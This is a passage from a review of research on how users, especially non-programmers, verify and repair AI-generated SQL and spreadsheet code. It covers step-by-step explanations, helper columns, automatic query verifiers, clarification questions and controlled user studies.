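These gains again come from simulated corrections, which Chen and colleagues prepared in advance. The starting model is stronger than EditSQL, so it has less room to improve. Even when all four stages are correct, more than 4% of the final queries on Spider are wrong, because the model writes the whole query from scratch and can make mistakes. STEPS avoids this by keeping the clauses that the user's edits don't affect.

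The fixed list of stages might help users notice missing steps, though. If the display always included a line for grouping, the manager would see "Grouping: none" under the faulty Leeds query and might ask how the system had added up each customer's orders. This would work only if empty stages stayed on the screen, and Chen and colleagues allowed them to be left out of their training data.

In SPOC-SQL's user study, more than 100 people rated three versions of the stage information, written by a general language model, by SPOC-SQL and by people. SPOC-SQL's ratings were close to the human version's. Chen and colleagues conclude that their simulated corrections are a good stand-in for real ones, but ratings of how good the information looks cannot show whether a person would have found the errors.

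*PleaSQLarify* (2026) reports twelve sessions in which people worked on query tasks with its interface. The sessions lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and each had a five-minute training video. One panel let participants adjust a query clause by clause, and another grouped related decisions and put the most important first. Participants gave feedback on both panels, but the two were part of the same interface, so the sessions were not a controlled test of whether either one helps people catch more errors.

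## Steps for generated spreadsheet and data-analysis code

A language model that answers a question about a spreadsheet often writes a short Python program instead of a SQL query. Steps are harder to produce for Python than for SQL. STEPS can translate SQL with a list of phrases because SQL has only a few clauses, which take effect in a fixed order. A Python program can do the same calculation in many ways, overwrite its own data partway through and run to hundreds of lines.

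*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes an Excel add-in that turns short Python programs into numbered steps. The user types a request next to her spreadsheet, and Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, writes the program. The add-in runs it and puts the result in the sheet. It shows her the steps instead of the Python, and she can edit, add or delete steps. When she clicks "Update & Go", the add-in joins the steps into a new request, and Codex writes a new program from it.

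STEPS changes only the clause that the user edited, but Codex writes the code again from the whole list, so the steps in that list have to work as instructions to the model as well as describe the program. Liu and colleagues call this grounded abstraction matching. Abstraction matching is the user's problem of finding words with the right amount of detail for the model, and the steps are grounded because they come from the code that Codex wrote for the user's own request. In an early trial without steps, five people reworded a failed request only twice on average before giving up, and one wondered whether plurals or capital letters mattered.

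### Counting "STS" instead of missions

In the paper's main example, a journalist has a table of astronauts. One column gives each astronaut's hours in space, and another lists their missions, separated by commas. She types "calculate average mission length", and Codex writes a program equivalent to this line, in which `df` is her table:

```python
df['Mission Length'] = df['Space Flight (hr)'] / df['Missions'].str.count('STS')
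```

The program divides the hours by the number of times the letters STS appear in the list of missions. Space shuttle flights have names like STS-119, so this works for astronauts who flew only on the shuttle. Here are three rows from the table that Liu and colleagues later used in their study:

| Astronaut | Hours | Missions | Program's average | Correct average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Altman | 1,236 | STS-90, STS-106, STS-109, STS-125 | 309 | 309 |
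| Joseph Acaba | 3,307 | STS-119, ISS-31/32 | 3,307 | 1,653.5 |
| Buzz Aldrin | 289 | Gemini 12, Apollo 11 | (empty) | 144.5 |

Of the 23 astronauts in that table, the program gets 17 right, leaves three cells empty and gives three wrong averages that look like any other number. The journalist notices the empty cells and reads the steps. Step 1 adds the new column, and step 2 is:

> column "Space Flight (hr)" divided by count "STS" from column "Missions"

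She can see that step 2 is wrong without knowing Python, because she knows that some missions have other names. She changes it to count the commas and add one, which gives the right number of missions for all 23 astronauts.

She read the steps because some cells were empty. If every astronaut had flown on the shuttle at least once, the column would have been full, and Acaba's 3,307 hours (about 138 days) is a believable length for a space station stay. The steps would still have contained the mistake, but she would have had less reason to read them.

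### From Python to numbered steps

Replacing each symbol with a fixed phrase works poorly for Python because the same symbol can mean different things. In `df['Missions']` the brackets select a column, but in `df['Missions'].str[0]` the second pair takes the first character of every entry. The `.str` is specific to pandas, Python's table library, and a spreadsheet user would not recognize it.

The add-in therefore works out the type of each part of the program, such as table, column or text. It uses the types to rewrite the program in a small intermediate language, which Liu and colleagues call the task-centric representation. Each operation in this language, such as selecting rows, selecting columns or adding a column, has a phrase attached. The wording also depends on the types, so `[0]` can become "first letter" in one place and "first word" in another.

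The last stage, layout, decides what goes on each line. If an operation acts on one thing, it gets its own line, and the thing it acts on goes on the lines before it. Counting STS on its own would produce two steps:

1. select column "Missions"
2. calculate count "STS"

Division acts on two values, so the add-in writes it as a single description, which puts the whole calculation in the astronaut example on one line. That line is short enough to read, but a formula with several nested divisions would probably be as hard to follow as a long paraphrase.

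The translation covers common table operations, including grouping, sums, splitting text and handling dates. It does not cover loops, if-statements or functions defined within the program. In the user study, it failed to produce steps for 13 of 159 requests, and in those cases the user had only the result.

### Sending the steps back unchanged

Since the steps are also instructions, Liu and colleagues could test whether they work. They had Codex write a program from a request, turned the program into steps and sent the unedited steps back to Codex. Then they compared the two programs and their outputs.

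| Source of the requests | Requests | Same code | Same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet questions from Stack Overflow, a programming forum | 126 | 58.7% | 85.7% |
| Participants in the user study | 191 | 72.8% | 84.8% |

The output matters more than the code, because Codex sometimes added lines that didn't change the result. Even by that measure, a user who clicked "Update & Go" without editing anything would have got a different answer about one time in seven. If each round of editing carried a similar risk for the parts she left alone, those parts would stay the same through three rounds only about 61% of the time. Current models are probably more consistent than Codex.

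The test also leaves out requests the add-in could not write steps for, and it does not check whether the first program was right. For example, the astronaut program would pass even if Codex counted STS both times.

Wording that suits the model does not always suit the user. "String" is a very effective way to tell Codex that a column holds text, but most spreadsheet users don't know the term, so Liu and colleagues chose "text" after checking that Codex interpreted it correctly. They also had to choose between "average" and "mean", the name of the Python function. Python counts list positions from zero, so Codex treated "the first item" as item 0 but "the item in position 1" as the second item. The add-in therefore adds one to such numbers before showing them and subtracts one before sending them back.

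Liu and colleagues designed their steps to reproduce the code, not to explain it. They point out that a good explanation might instead summarise the code or use a picture. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) describes the steps as doing both jobs, since they reflect how the system understood the request and how it will carry it out. For someone checking a program, 'count "STS" from column "Missions"' is rather terse. "Divide the hours by how often the letters STS appear in the list of missions" would be easier to judge, and a current model could probably follow it just as well.

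### The study with 24 spreadsheet users

Liu and colleagues gave 12 people the add-in with steps and another 12 a version without them. The second version offered general advice on writing requests for language models, encouraging users to break the task into steps themselves, specify the kind of result they expected and confirm that the request needed no background knowledge. Participants had up to 15 minutes for each of three tasks, on tables of about 25 rows, and thought aloud as they worked. The researchers described the tasks in a roundabout way so that people would find their own words.

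| | With steps | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time for all three tasks | 32 min 38 s | 27 min 51 s |
| Requests before a solution, Super Bowl task | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Requests before a solution, astronaut task | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Requests before a solution, house task | 4.5 | 2.4 |

Everyone solved every task. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the two groups gave similar ratings for effort and ease of use.

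The groups did differ in how they recovered from a wrong result. One task asked how many Super Bowls the city of New Orleans had won. Codex often counted the three games in the table that were played in New Orleans, although the New Orleans Saints had won only one Super Bowl. A participant said she "immediately" saw "Host City" in the steps and knew to point the system to the "Winner" column.

In the house task, people had to find houses that met three conditions, and Codex often handled only one or two. People with steps were more likely to recognise a partial answer and build on it. Over the whole study, they moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 for the other group, and started over 8 times, compared with 12. The overall pattern of rewriting differed significantly between the groups, but the test treated every rewrite as independent even though each person contributed many.

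The study shows how people recover from errors and come to understand the system. It can't show how many errors the steps help people catch, because everyone eventually succeeded and the tables were small enough to check by eye. The comparison group also had no description of the generated program, though a paraphrase such as "Count the Super Bowls played in New Orleans" would have exposed the same mistake. Only three of the 24 participants had little or no programming experience, and 14 were at least moderately experienced.

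### ColDeco and its helper columns

A program can match the user's request and still fail on her data. Suppose she asks for a column of initials made from people's first, middle and last names. The steps look right, but anyone without a middle name gets an empty cell. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) presents ColDeco, another Excel add-in, for finding this kind of error. It includes a plain-language description similar to Liu and colleagues' steps and adds two views of the data.

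Helper columns split a calculation into its parts. If the user expands the initials column, ColDeco adds one column with the first two initials joined and another with the last initial. She can then expand the column of joined initials and use the empty cells to find the missing middle names. In the astronaut table, a helper column would show a count of 1 next to Acaba's two missions.

ColDeco shows the user a few summary rows to check. To choose them, it tags every value that is an error, empty text, true or positive, and the values of columns with at most three different text values. It tags intermediate columns too, then groups rows with identical tags and shows one row from each group. With 11 names, two of which lack a middle name, the user sees one row where the code works and one where it doesn't.

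This would find Aldrin's empty cell at once. But Acaba's average is positive, so he would fall into the same group as astronauts whose averages are correct, and ColDeco might display one of their rows instead of his.

Ferdowsi and colleagues asked 24 people to judge four generated columns, with seven minutes for each. Two of the columns were correct, and two had bugs that affected a few rows. Everyone had descriptions and summary rows for all four tasks, but helper columns for only two.

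| Column | Judgements | Right | Wrong | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (2 tasks) | 48 | 43 | 5 wrong or out of time | |
| Faulty (2 tasks) | 48 | 20 | 12 | 16 |

These figures combine the conditions with and without helper columns. Among people who reached a verdict on a faulty column, 12 of 32 accepted it. However, the correct columns came from the simpler tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the bugs rather than task difficulty.

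Helper columns did not measurably improve the judgements. On one faulty column, which marked popular TV shows, two people with helper columns were right, six were wrong and four ran out of time. Without helper columns, seven were right, three were wrong and two ran out of time. This difference favoured the group without helper columns but was not statistically significant. The column's code was a chain of if-statements with a bug in the last one, and users had to expand the column four times to reach it. Ferdowsi and colleagues suspect that this overwhelmed people who had only just learned the tool. Participants still rated helper columns 4.5 out of 5.

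Most of these participants could program, and every group in the study had an inspection tool. Microsoft introduced ColDeco together with FxD, another tool for debugging spreadsheets. *Co-audit* (2023) discusses ColDeco and Liu and colleagues' steps as ways to double-check a model's output.

### Longer programs, and edits that change later steps

The programs in these studies were short. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) question whether editing steps derived from the code would work for longer scripts. They watched 15 people who regularly analysed data in Python use ChatGPT with a plugin that ran its code. Replies averaged 24 lines of code, and conversations averaged 20 replies. Participants lost track of the model's earlier assumptions and asked for an undo button.

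Kazemitabaar and colleagues then built two interfaces on GPT-4 Turbo. Phasewise shows the whole analysis in three parts that the user can edit: assumptions about the data and the output, a plan, and the code. Stepwise works on one subgoal at a time. It lists assumptions and actions, lets the user change them, writes and runs the code, and then proposes the next subgoal. In both, the text comes before the code, and as with KathDB's query sketch, the code may not follow the plan even when the plan is correct.

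Eighteen people who knew Python well tried both interfaces and an ordinary chat, doing two tasks on each. The researchers chose tasks that all three systems got wrong in all ten trial runs. One task was to find the top five Nivea products, but the data listed several Nivea sub-brands and the ratings needed cleaning.

| | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task attempts | 36 | 36 | 36 |
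| Times a participant declared a task finished with an error left | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks never completed | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The number of remaining errors falls as the steps get smaller, but the differences could easily be chance (*p* = 0.61), and completion times did not differ significantly either. Participants felt more in control with the two new interfaces and found checking easier. Although they could read every line of the code and the researchers had told them that finding the model's mistakes was their job, they said they were finished too early 31 times.

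Longer programs also make editing riskier. Suppose the manager's orders are in a spreadsheet, and a generated script does this:

1. Clean up the amounts, some of which have a pound sign.
2. Remove refunds.
3. Add up each customer's orders.
4. Count the customers with a total above £100.

She decides that refunds should reduce a customer's total, so she edits step 2. The software can run the existing code for steps 3 and 4 on the new data, which changes only the results. If it has the model rewrite that code instead, the model might also change how it adds up orders, and she has to recheck steps she had already approved.

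When a user edits a step, Kazemitabaar and colleagues' interfaces regenerate everything below it. This erased changes that participants had made further down, although a separate tab kept the old version. Some participants then avoided editing early steps, even when the mistake was there. One worried about having to "read everything every time" she made a small change. Another suggested highlighting the outdated later steps instead of regenerating them, which seems a better default, at least for people who cannot skim code.

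Some generated code also went straight to the final result or overwrote its own tables, so participants had no intermediate results to inspect. They added steps just to display a few groups that they could check by hand. A non-programmer could ask for such steps too, if she knew which groups to look at.

### How people check analyses in practice

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu and colleagues gave 22 analysts model-written analyses with explanations, code, charts and interactive tables. According to a summary in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), analysts comfortable with code read it, while others turned to the explanations or the original data when they were unsure where an intermediate result came from. Many also did sanity checks on the data. But Gu and colleagues found that analysts had to understand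 sums, averages and counts to see how the model had grouped the data.

Outside such studies, people often check less. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classifies roughly 500 scientists' accounts of how they check generated code:

| Method | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Run the code | 52.8% |
| Inspect the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Look at a plot | 16.2% |
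| Compare with a known result | 7.5% |
| Ask the model to explain the code | 2.8% |

Running the code is the most common check and also the weakest, since it mostly shows that the code does not crash. The accounts are short self-reports, so some people probably did more than they mentioned. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* adds that a biologist may need to compare a result with images of the tissue, and know the specimen, to judge whether an analysis suits it. Steps alone cannot provide that knowledge of the specimen.

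### Business users who saw only the explanation

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) is the closest of these studies to the manager's situation. The researchers recruited ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science. Each participant read eight analyses of a television company's sales data, written by a language model. Each analysis described the methods and results but did not show the code. The researchers corrected the descriptions by hand where they did not match the code. They warned participants before every task that the model often made mistakes, and offered a $6 bonus to the three who did best.

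Participants still missed most of the flaws. Nobody noticed some of the serious ones, and many of the others were each reported by only one person. Participants were better at spotting explicit errors than omissions. Most didn't point out that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, though a marketing professional would know that holidays matter. This supports the earlier worry that the manager will overlook a missing grouping step.

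In a second survey, Virk and Liu laid the descriptions out as clearly separated steps and tested them on 18 new participants. Detection improved substantially for only one flaw, in which the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Eight of nine people who read the steps noticed it, compared with five of ten who had read ordinary paragraphs. With groups that small, the difference could be chance (an exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.14). The second survey also used newly generated analyses, so the layout was not the only change.

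On half of their tasks, participants also saw two alternatives under each step, such as a different way to measure a forecast's accuracy. With the alternatives shown, only four of nine people noticed the price error. On four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Virk and Liu think the alternatives may have made people think harder in general. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical, and many said they would rather have seen graphs and concrete results than descriptions of statistical methods.

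## Letting software check the query and asking only about what is in doubt

One response to results like Virk and Liu's is to write clearer steps. Another is to stop asking people to read every step.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, each query takes six steps, and each wrong query contains one wrong step. A user who checks a hundred queries reads 600 steps to find 20 wrong ones, or one in thirty. With a model that is right 95% of the time, one step in 120 is wrong. Elgohary and colleagues' paid crowd workers took about six minutes per judgement, and nearly half the students offered I-Rex chose not to use it. A manager with other work to do would probably stop reading long before she reached the wrong step. She would do better to check only the few points that are in doubt, which software can look for by checking the query itself or by comparing it with other queries the model might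 have written.

### Checking a query without an answer key

Alrashed and colleagues separate verifying a query from writing it. A verifier receives the question, the generated query and a description of the database, then accepts or rejects the query. It has no reference query and runs nothing on the real data. The verifier is a fresh copy of a language model that has no record of how the query was generated, so it is less likely to repeat the reasoning behind a mistake.

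They compared three methods, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. The simplest, direct critique, asks the model whether the query answers the question. Many text-to-SQL systems already do this.

Round-trip critique automates the comparison that von Däniken gave to crowd workers. One copy of the model turns the query back into a question without seeing the original question. Another copy rates how well the two questions match from 1 to 5, and the verifier rejects the query if the score is below 4. For the faulty Leeds query, the generated question might be "How many orders over £100 did Leeds customers place in 2025?", which should score low. If the model writes "How many Leeds customers spent over £100 in 2025?" instead, the faulty query passes.

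Synthetic execution automates the hand calculation from DIY. The model invents a small database, works out the answer to the user's question from it, and then runs the query on the same rows. If the two answers differ, the verifier rejects the query. In a variant, the model invents the answer first and then builds rows to fit it. The method depends on the model being better at inventing a few rows with a clear answer than at writing flawless SQL. It catches the Leeds error if the invented shop has a customer with orders of £60 and £70, but misses it if the query happens to give the right answer on the invented rows.

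Alrashed and colleagues tested the methods on queries for three benchmarks, including Spider and BIRD:

| Method | Wrong queries passed | Right queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 77.5% | 6.2% |
| Round-trip critique | 65.8% | 15.8% |
| Synthetic execution | 59.5% | 16.9% |
| All three must accept | 36.4% | 32.6% |

The strictest setting rejects 64% of the wrong queries, but also a third of the right ones. If 80% of queries are right, a check must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong query as a right one to do better than accepting everything. Direct critique is 3.6 times as likely, and the strictest setting is only about twice as likely.

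Faulty reference queries in the benchmarks affect these figures. Alrashed and colleagues examined 90 reference queries that synthetic execution had rejected and judged 63 of them faulty, including some for ambiguous questions. From this sample they estimate that the method actually passes about 41% of wrong queries and rejects about 4% of right ones. At those rates it would be fourteen times as likely to reject a wrong query as a right one, enough to improve on any model that is right less than about 93% of the time. The sample was small and the researchers judged the queries themselves, and their 99% confidence interval for the share of right queries rejected runs from 1.8% to 8.6%. Even so, the table probably understates how well synthetic execution works.

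They also examined 40 queries that had been checked with round-trip critique and synthetic execution together, ten for each combination of right or wrong and accepted or rejected. The wrong queries that the verifier accepted often had a filter that was too broad, such as an AND changed to an OR, or left out a column the user had asked for. Missing sums and groupings were common among the errors it caught, which is encouraging for the Leeds query. The verifier rejected some right queries because they used an unusual method or added a harmless clean-up step. In another case, the invented database recorded missing heights as −1, so a correct query for an average gave a wrong result.

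### What to do with a rejected query

Alrashed and colleagues propose that the system should withhold a rejected query and tell the user that it has failed. They tried this with a query generator that was right 73% of the time. For every hundred questions, the outcomes by the benchmarks' own answer keys were:

| Check | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
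| None | 73 | 27 | 0 |
| Synthetic execution | 57 | 15 | 28 |
| All three must accept | 49 | 10 | 41 |

The strictest check prevents 17 wrong answers but also 24 right ones. On the TrustSQL score, this is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good, as is probably the case for a figure in a budget.

Instead of withholding an answer, the system could show the steps, or a few rows, only when a check fails. Under the strictest setting, the user would look at 41 queries instead of 100, and 17 of the 41 would be wrong. She would still receive ten wrong answers with no warning, and might trust them more because the software had passed them.

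The checks also take time, averaging 8 seconds for direct critique, 41 for round-trip critique and 51 for synthetic execution. A manager could read a paraphrase in less time than either of the last two takes, but she could do something else while the software ran.

Newer models may not be much better at checking queries. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) measures how often a verifier scores a right query above a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026, reached 77.6%, and the much older GPT-4o reached 77.0%. Errors in the answer key may limit how high any verifier can score. *TraceSQL* (2026) describes a verifier that estimates the probability that a query is correct from 67 signals, including how ambiguous the question is. Its training labels were based on whether queries matched the benchmark's reference results, so it may have learned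 some of the annotators' mistakes.

### Intentions the user never expressed

Even a perfect verifier could check the query only against what the user typed. If the manager wants refunds deducted from each customer's spending but doesn't say so, a query that ignores refunds may match what she typed and still give her the wrong number. A better model would not solve this, because only she knows that she wants refunds deducted.

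In an example from Alrashed and colleagues, a user asks for the most popular state for distributing commodities. "Most popular" could mean the state with the most records or the one with the largest volume of goods. They argue that systems should not simply refuse such questions the way they might refuse a question about data that doesn't exist. A system could return a result for each reasonable reading or ask the user which one she means.

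Requests for database queries are often unclear. *PleaSQLarify* cites CoSQL, a dataset of conversations in which people asked SQL experts for queries. In 31.9% of 2,459 interactions, at least one request needed clarification. One way for software to decide what to ask is to look at where the model's own attempts at the query disagree.

Many systems already generate several queries and compare them. *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models* (2026), for example, trains a verifier to choose the most faithful query from a set of candidates. The user sees only the chosen query. If the candidates differ because her question was unclear, the software has picked an interpretation for her.

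### How PleaSQLarify chooses a question

*PleaSQLarify* instead presents the differences as a series of yes-or-no decisions. It asks a language model (GPT-4o in the study) for a query 50 times, with enough randomness that the answers vary. It drops any that aren't valid SQL and splits the rest into small pieces called atomic features, such as "GROUP BY name" or "SELECT city". It then lists which features each query has and which it lacks.

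The software then runs the candidates on a test database and groups those with similar results, because two queries can look very different and do the same thing. To find the characteristic features of each group, it calculates each feature's lift, which is the share of the group's queries that have the feature divided by the share of all candidates that have it. A lift above 1 means the feature is more common in the group than elsewhere. Features that belong together can form a single decision.

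Suppose the 50 candidates for the Leeds question fall into three groups:

| What the query counts | Candidates | Result on the first eight rows |
|---|---|---|
| Orders over £100 | 15 | 3 |
| Customers with at least one order over £100 | 10 | 1 |
| Customers whose orders total more than £100 | 25 | 2 |

The feature "HAVING SUM(amount) > 100" occurs in every query of the last group and in half of all candidates, so its lift in that group is 1 / 0.5 = 2.

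To choose which decision to show first, PleaSQLarify calculates the expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce the uncertainty about what the user means. It measures uncertainty as entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each meaning. If the probabilities match the shares of candidates (0.3, 0.2 and 0.5), *H* is 1.49 bits. A "yes" to the condition on the total leaves one meaning and no uncertainty. A "no" leaves two meanings with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.97 bits. Each answer is equally likely, so the average uncertainty left is 0.49 bits and the gain is 1 bit. Asking whether the query should contain DISTINCT, which only the middle group uses, would gain just 0.72 bits. PleaSQLarify would therefore ask about the total first.

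After each answer, it removes the candidates that don't fit, regroups the rest and chooses again. If the manager says yes, only the 25 correct queries remain. They may be written differently, but they all return the same answer, so she has nothing left to decide. If she says no, one more question settles whether to count orders or customers.

The designers tested the method on AMBROSIA, a benchmark of ambiguous questions, with a simulated user who always answered correctly. The method often narrowed the candidates to a set of equivalent queries within three to five decisions, while simpler ways of choosing what to ask could take many more.

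### Each order or each customer's total

PleaSQLarify would show the Leeds decision as a piece of SQL, highlighted in red within an example query, with "Yes" and "No" buttons below. The manager couldn't read it. The designers acknowledge this and suggest wording decisions as plain questions, which here could be:

*Should the £100 apply to each order, or to each customer's total for 2025?*

The user can answer this question in a few seconds. The software could also ask it using example rows: "Amira placed two orders in 2025, for £60 and £70. Should she count?" If the user says yes, the query must use the total of each customer's orders.

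The software compares the faulty query with other candidates, shows her the missing grouping and asks about it. The grouping wouldn't appear in a list of the faulty query's own steps.

This method works only if some of the candidate queries are right. If the model puts the condition on single orders in all 50 attempts, the software finds no disagreement and asks the user nothing. Models often repeat their mistakes. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, self-consistency, or how often a model writes the same query when asked again, ranked a right query above a wrong one only about 67% of the time. This was better than guessing but worse than asking a model to judge the query.

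The test data can also hide a difference between queries. On the five-order sample, the faulty and correct queries both return 2, so PleaSQLarify would put them in the same group and treat the difference as unimportant.

### The study with 12 SQL users

The designers tested the interface on 12 computer science graduate students and professionals, all of whom knew some SQL. They gave each participant five tasks based on ambiguous questions about a film database. For each task, participants described one plausible meaning of the question, explored the candidates and then tried to reach a query with that meaning.

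The interface displayed the candidates on a map, each drawn as a small rectangle with the proportions of its result table. Candidates that contained the feature in question were red and the rest were blue. Other panels showed the current decision, the features likely to be in the final query and its result. Participants could undo any decision.

Participants completed 84.4% of the subtasks, counting partial solutions. Four said they had not realised a question was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives. One noticed that a request for films "lasting 2 hours" could mean exactly two hours or at least two hours. Five found a query they preferred to the one they had in mind.

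Seven of the 12 participants failed to find their original meaning in at least one task, though they settled on another that satisfied them. This happened partly because the designers fixed the set of candidates at the start, since generating 50 new ones after each decision could take up to 400 calls to the model. One participant often wanted to see every column, but few candidates offered this. Another said she felt she was "validating more, rather than being in control".

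The study supports the idea that seeing alternatives helps people notice ambiguity. It had no group using steps or a paraphrase, and it didn't measure how often participants would have accepted a wrong query. Participants gave the system an average of 5.75 out of 7 for making decisions understandable. The decisions were harder to interpret without the example query. Grouped decisions averaged 5.3 and single features 4.9, although all participants knew some SQL.

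### What data assistants show in late 2026

The main commercial products use automatic checks and occasional questions, but they rely heavily on showing the code and marking answers that an expert has approved in advance.

| Product | What the user can inspect | Mark on approved answers |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks Genie | source tables, model-written thinking steps, SQL, filters | "Trusted" |
| Snowflake CoWork | source data and SQL | green shield |
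| Copilot in Microsoft's Power BI | fields, measures and filters | checkmark and matched phrase |

Databricks' *Use a Genie space to explore business data*, written under the product's earlier name, explains that users can expand a section to see how Genie interpreted the question, click "Show code" to see the query, and edit the filters. In the Leeds example, the manager could probably change £100 to £200 but not turn the filter into a condition on each customer's total. The thinking steps in the expanded section, like KathDB's query sketch, may not match what the SQL does. The guide's list of what a response can contain does not include sample rows run through the query or rival queries.

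Snowflake emphasises that users can trace answers to the source data and queries. The green shield comes from its description of Snowflake Intelligence. The company has since renamed the product CoWork, according to Techzine's *Snowflake CoWork gets AI upgrades for knowledge workers*. A link to the exact SQL helps an analyst, but Copilot's panel is easier for someone who can't read SQL. SumProduct's *How Copilot Arrived at This* (2025) explains that the panel lists the data and filters behind a chart, and that clicking a field shows how Copilot aggregated it. If "amount" appeared there without a sum, the manager would have a useful clue.

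An approval mark means that an expert has checked the stored query, but the query may still not fit the new question. Databricks warns that Genie occasionally picks the wrong one. To help users catch this, Microsoft displays the stored phrase that Copilot matched to their request. This is a paraphrase check, so a loose phrase such as "Leeds customers spending over £100" could describe either version of the query.

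Databricks also has a preview feature, Inspect, that checks queries automatically. According to *Genie Agents concepts*, once a user turns it on, Inspect writes smaller queries to test parts of the original, such as filter values, date ranges, joins and aggregations. If it finds a problem, it writes a new query, compares the two and returns the better one. Snowflake's extended thinking similarly checks a query's logic and joins before running it. Neither company's description gives the rate at which the check passes wrong queries or rejects correct ones.

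Genie can ask a follow-up question when it cannot answer, and its Agent mode may ask one to clarify what the user means. But the faulty Leeds query runs without an error, so Genie might not ask about it. The Databricks guide tells users to check the accuracy of every response. For a manager who can't read SQL, the most useful control may be the "Request review" button, which sends the response to a colleague who can.

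## What controlled studies show about finding and repairing errors

Three controlled studies have measured how well people find and fix query errors themselves with the displays described so far, and their results conflict. Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* that three aids, including DIY, were no better than editing the SQL by hand. Tian and colleagues found that people did far better with STEPS than with DIY, and later reported almost the same advantage for SQLucid.

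| | Ning and colleagues | STEPS | SQLucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 26 | 24 | 30 |
| Participants with little or no SQL | 9 | 10 | 15 |
| First queries that were already right | none | not reported | 48–51% |
| Could participants edit the SQL? | yes | no | no |
| Spider's hardest questions | left out | included | included |
| Accuracy with SQL editing alone | 55% | | |
| Accuracy with SQLVis | 60% | | |
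| Accuracy with MISP | 53% | 57% | 56% |
| Accuracy with DIY | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Accuracy with the researchers' own tool | | 86% | 85% |

Accuracy here is the share of finished queries that were right. It leaves out queries that people skipped or had no time for.

The studies conflict even though their research teams overlap. All five researchers behind the first study also worked on STEPS, and four of the six STEPS researchers went on to build SQLucid. The studies differ mainly in what they asked people to do.

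### Repairing queries that are all wrong

Ning and colleagues recruited 26 people on a university campus in the American Midwest. Nine had little or no experience of SQL, ten had taken an introductory course or understood the syntax, and seven were experienced. Each had 45 minutes to repair as many queries as possible and got through 22 on average. A web application randomly picked each query from those that three text-to-SQL models had got wrong, along with one of four conditions: DIY, SQLVis, MISP or no aid. In every condition, participants could edit the SQL by hand.

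MISP shows the user the generated SQL to mark as right or wrong. If the user marks it wrong, MISP predicts where the error is and displays a question about that part, such as whether a certain column belongs in the query. The answer changes the probabilities the model uses to build the next version. Such questions would not help the manager correct the Leeds query, because the correct version uses the same columns and the same figure of 100.

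| Condition | Repaired correctly | Mean time for a correct repair | Mean time on easy queries | Ranked most useful by | Ranked least useful by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL editing alone | 55% | 110 s | 32 s | 7 | 6 |
| DIY | 56% | 111 s | 56 s | 13 | 0 |
| SQLVis | 60% | 116 s | 79 s | 5 | 4 |
| MISP | 53% | 129 s | 96 s | 1 | 16 |

The differences in accuracy (*p* = 0.82) and overall time (*p* = 0.52) could easily be chance, but participants took longer on easy queries with the aids (*p* = 0.04). One experienced participant called DIY's step-by-step execution redundant, since "most errors can be found at first glance".

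MISP was unpopular because it often introduced new errors. When one participant asked it to change a column in SELECT, it also changed the column in the JOIN. SQLVis had the highest accuracy, but only five people ranked it first, so preferences are a poor guide to which display works.

The study was too small to rule out that the aids help. Each condition covered at most about 140 queries, so any difference between two conditions has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way. A ten-point gain from DIY would be consistent with the data.

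The breakdown by difficulty is even less precise. On hard queries, people repaired 21% with editing alone and 36% with either DIY or SQLVis. All twelve percentages in that breakdown are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that each is based on 14 queries. If so, people repaired three hard queries with editing alone and five with each of the two tools.

*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* extends the same group's 2023 conference paper, *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair*, so the two count as one study.

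### Counting unused aids as plain editing

Participants did not have to use the aid on their screen. When someone ignored it and edited the SQL directly, Ning and colleagues counted the query as one repaired by plain editing. This happened often:

| SQL experience | Used DIY when offered | Used SQLVis when offered | Used MISP when offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 53% | 43% | 41% |
| Intermediate | 84% | 90% | 44% |
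| Little or none | 86% | 88% | 38% |

By a rough count, half of the queries in the plain-editing group came from people who had been offered an aid and ignored it. These people were often experienced, and they may have ignored the aid most when the error was obvious, so random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half the queries are easy, and people repair 80% of those with or without an aid. On hard queries, they repair 20% alone and 40% with the aid. If everyone ignores the aid on easy queries, then out of 100 queries with the aid and 100 without, the counts are:

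| | Easy | Hard | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as plain editing | 100 | 50 | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Counted as aided | 0 | 50 | 20 of 50 (40%) |

The aid doubles the success rate on hard queries but still looks worse than having no aid. Comparing people by whether they were offered the aid would correctly show 60% success with it and 50% without. In the actual study, the rule probably made the aids look somewhat worse than they were, but the published figures don't show by how much.

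The rule matters less for a manager who can't read SQL, since she can't edit the query without an aid. Ning and colleagues break down the use of each aid by experience, but not the success rate, so that rate combines the nine people most like her with 17 who could read the query.

### Errors that a menu cannot fix

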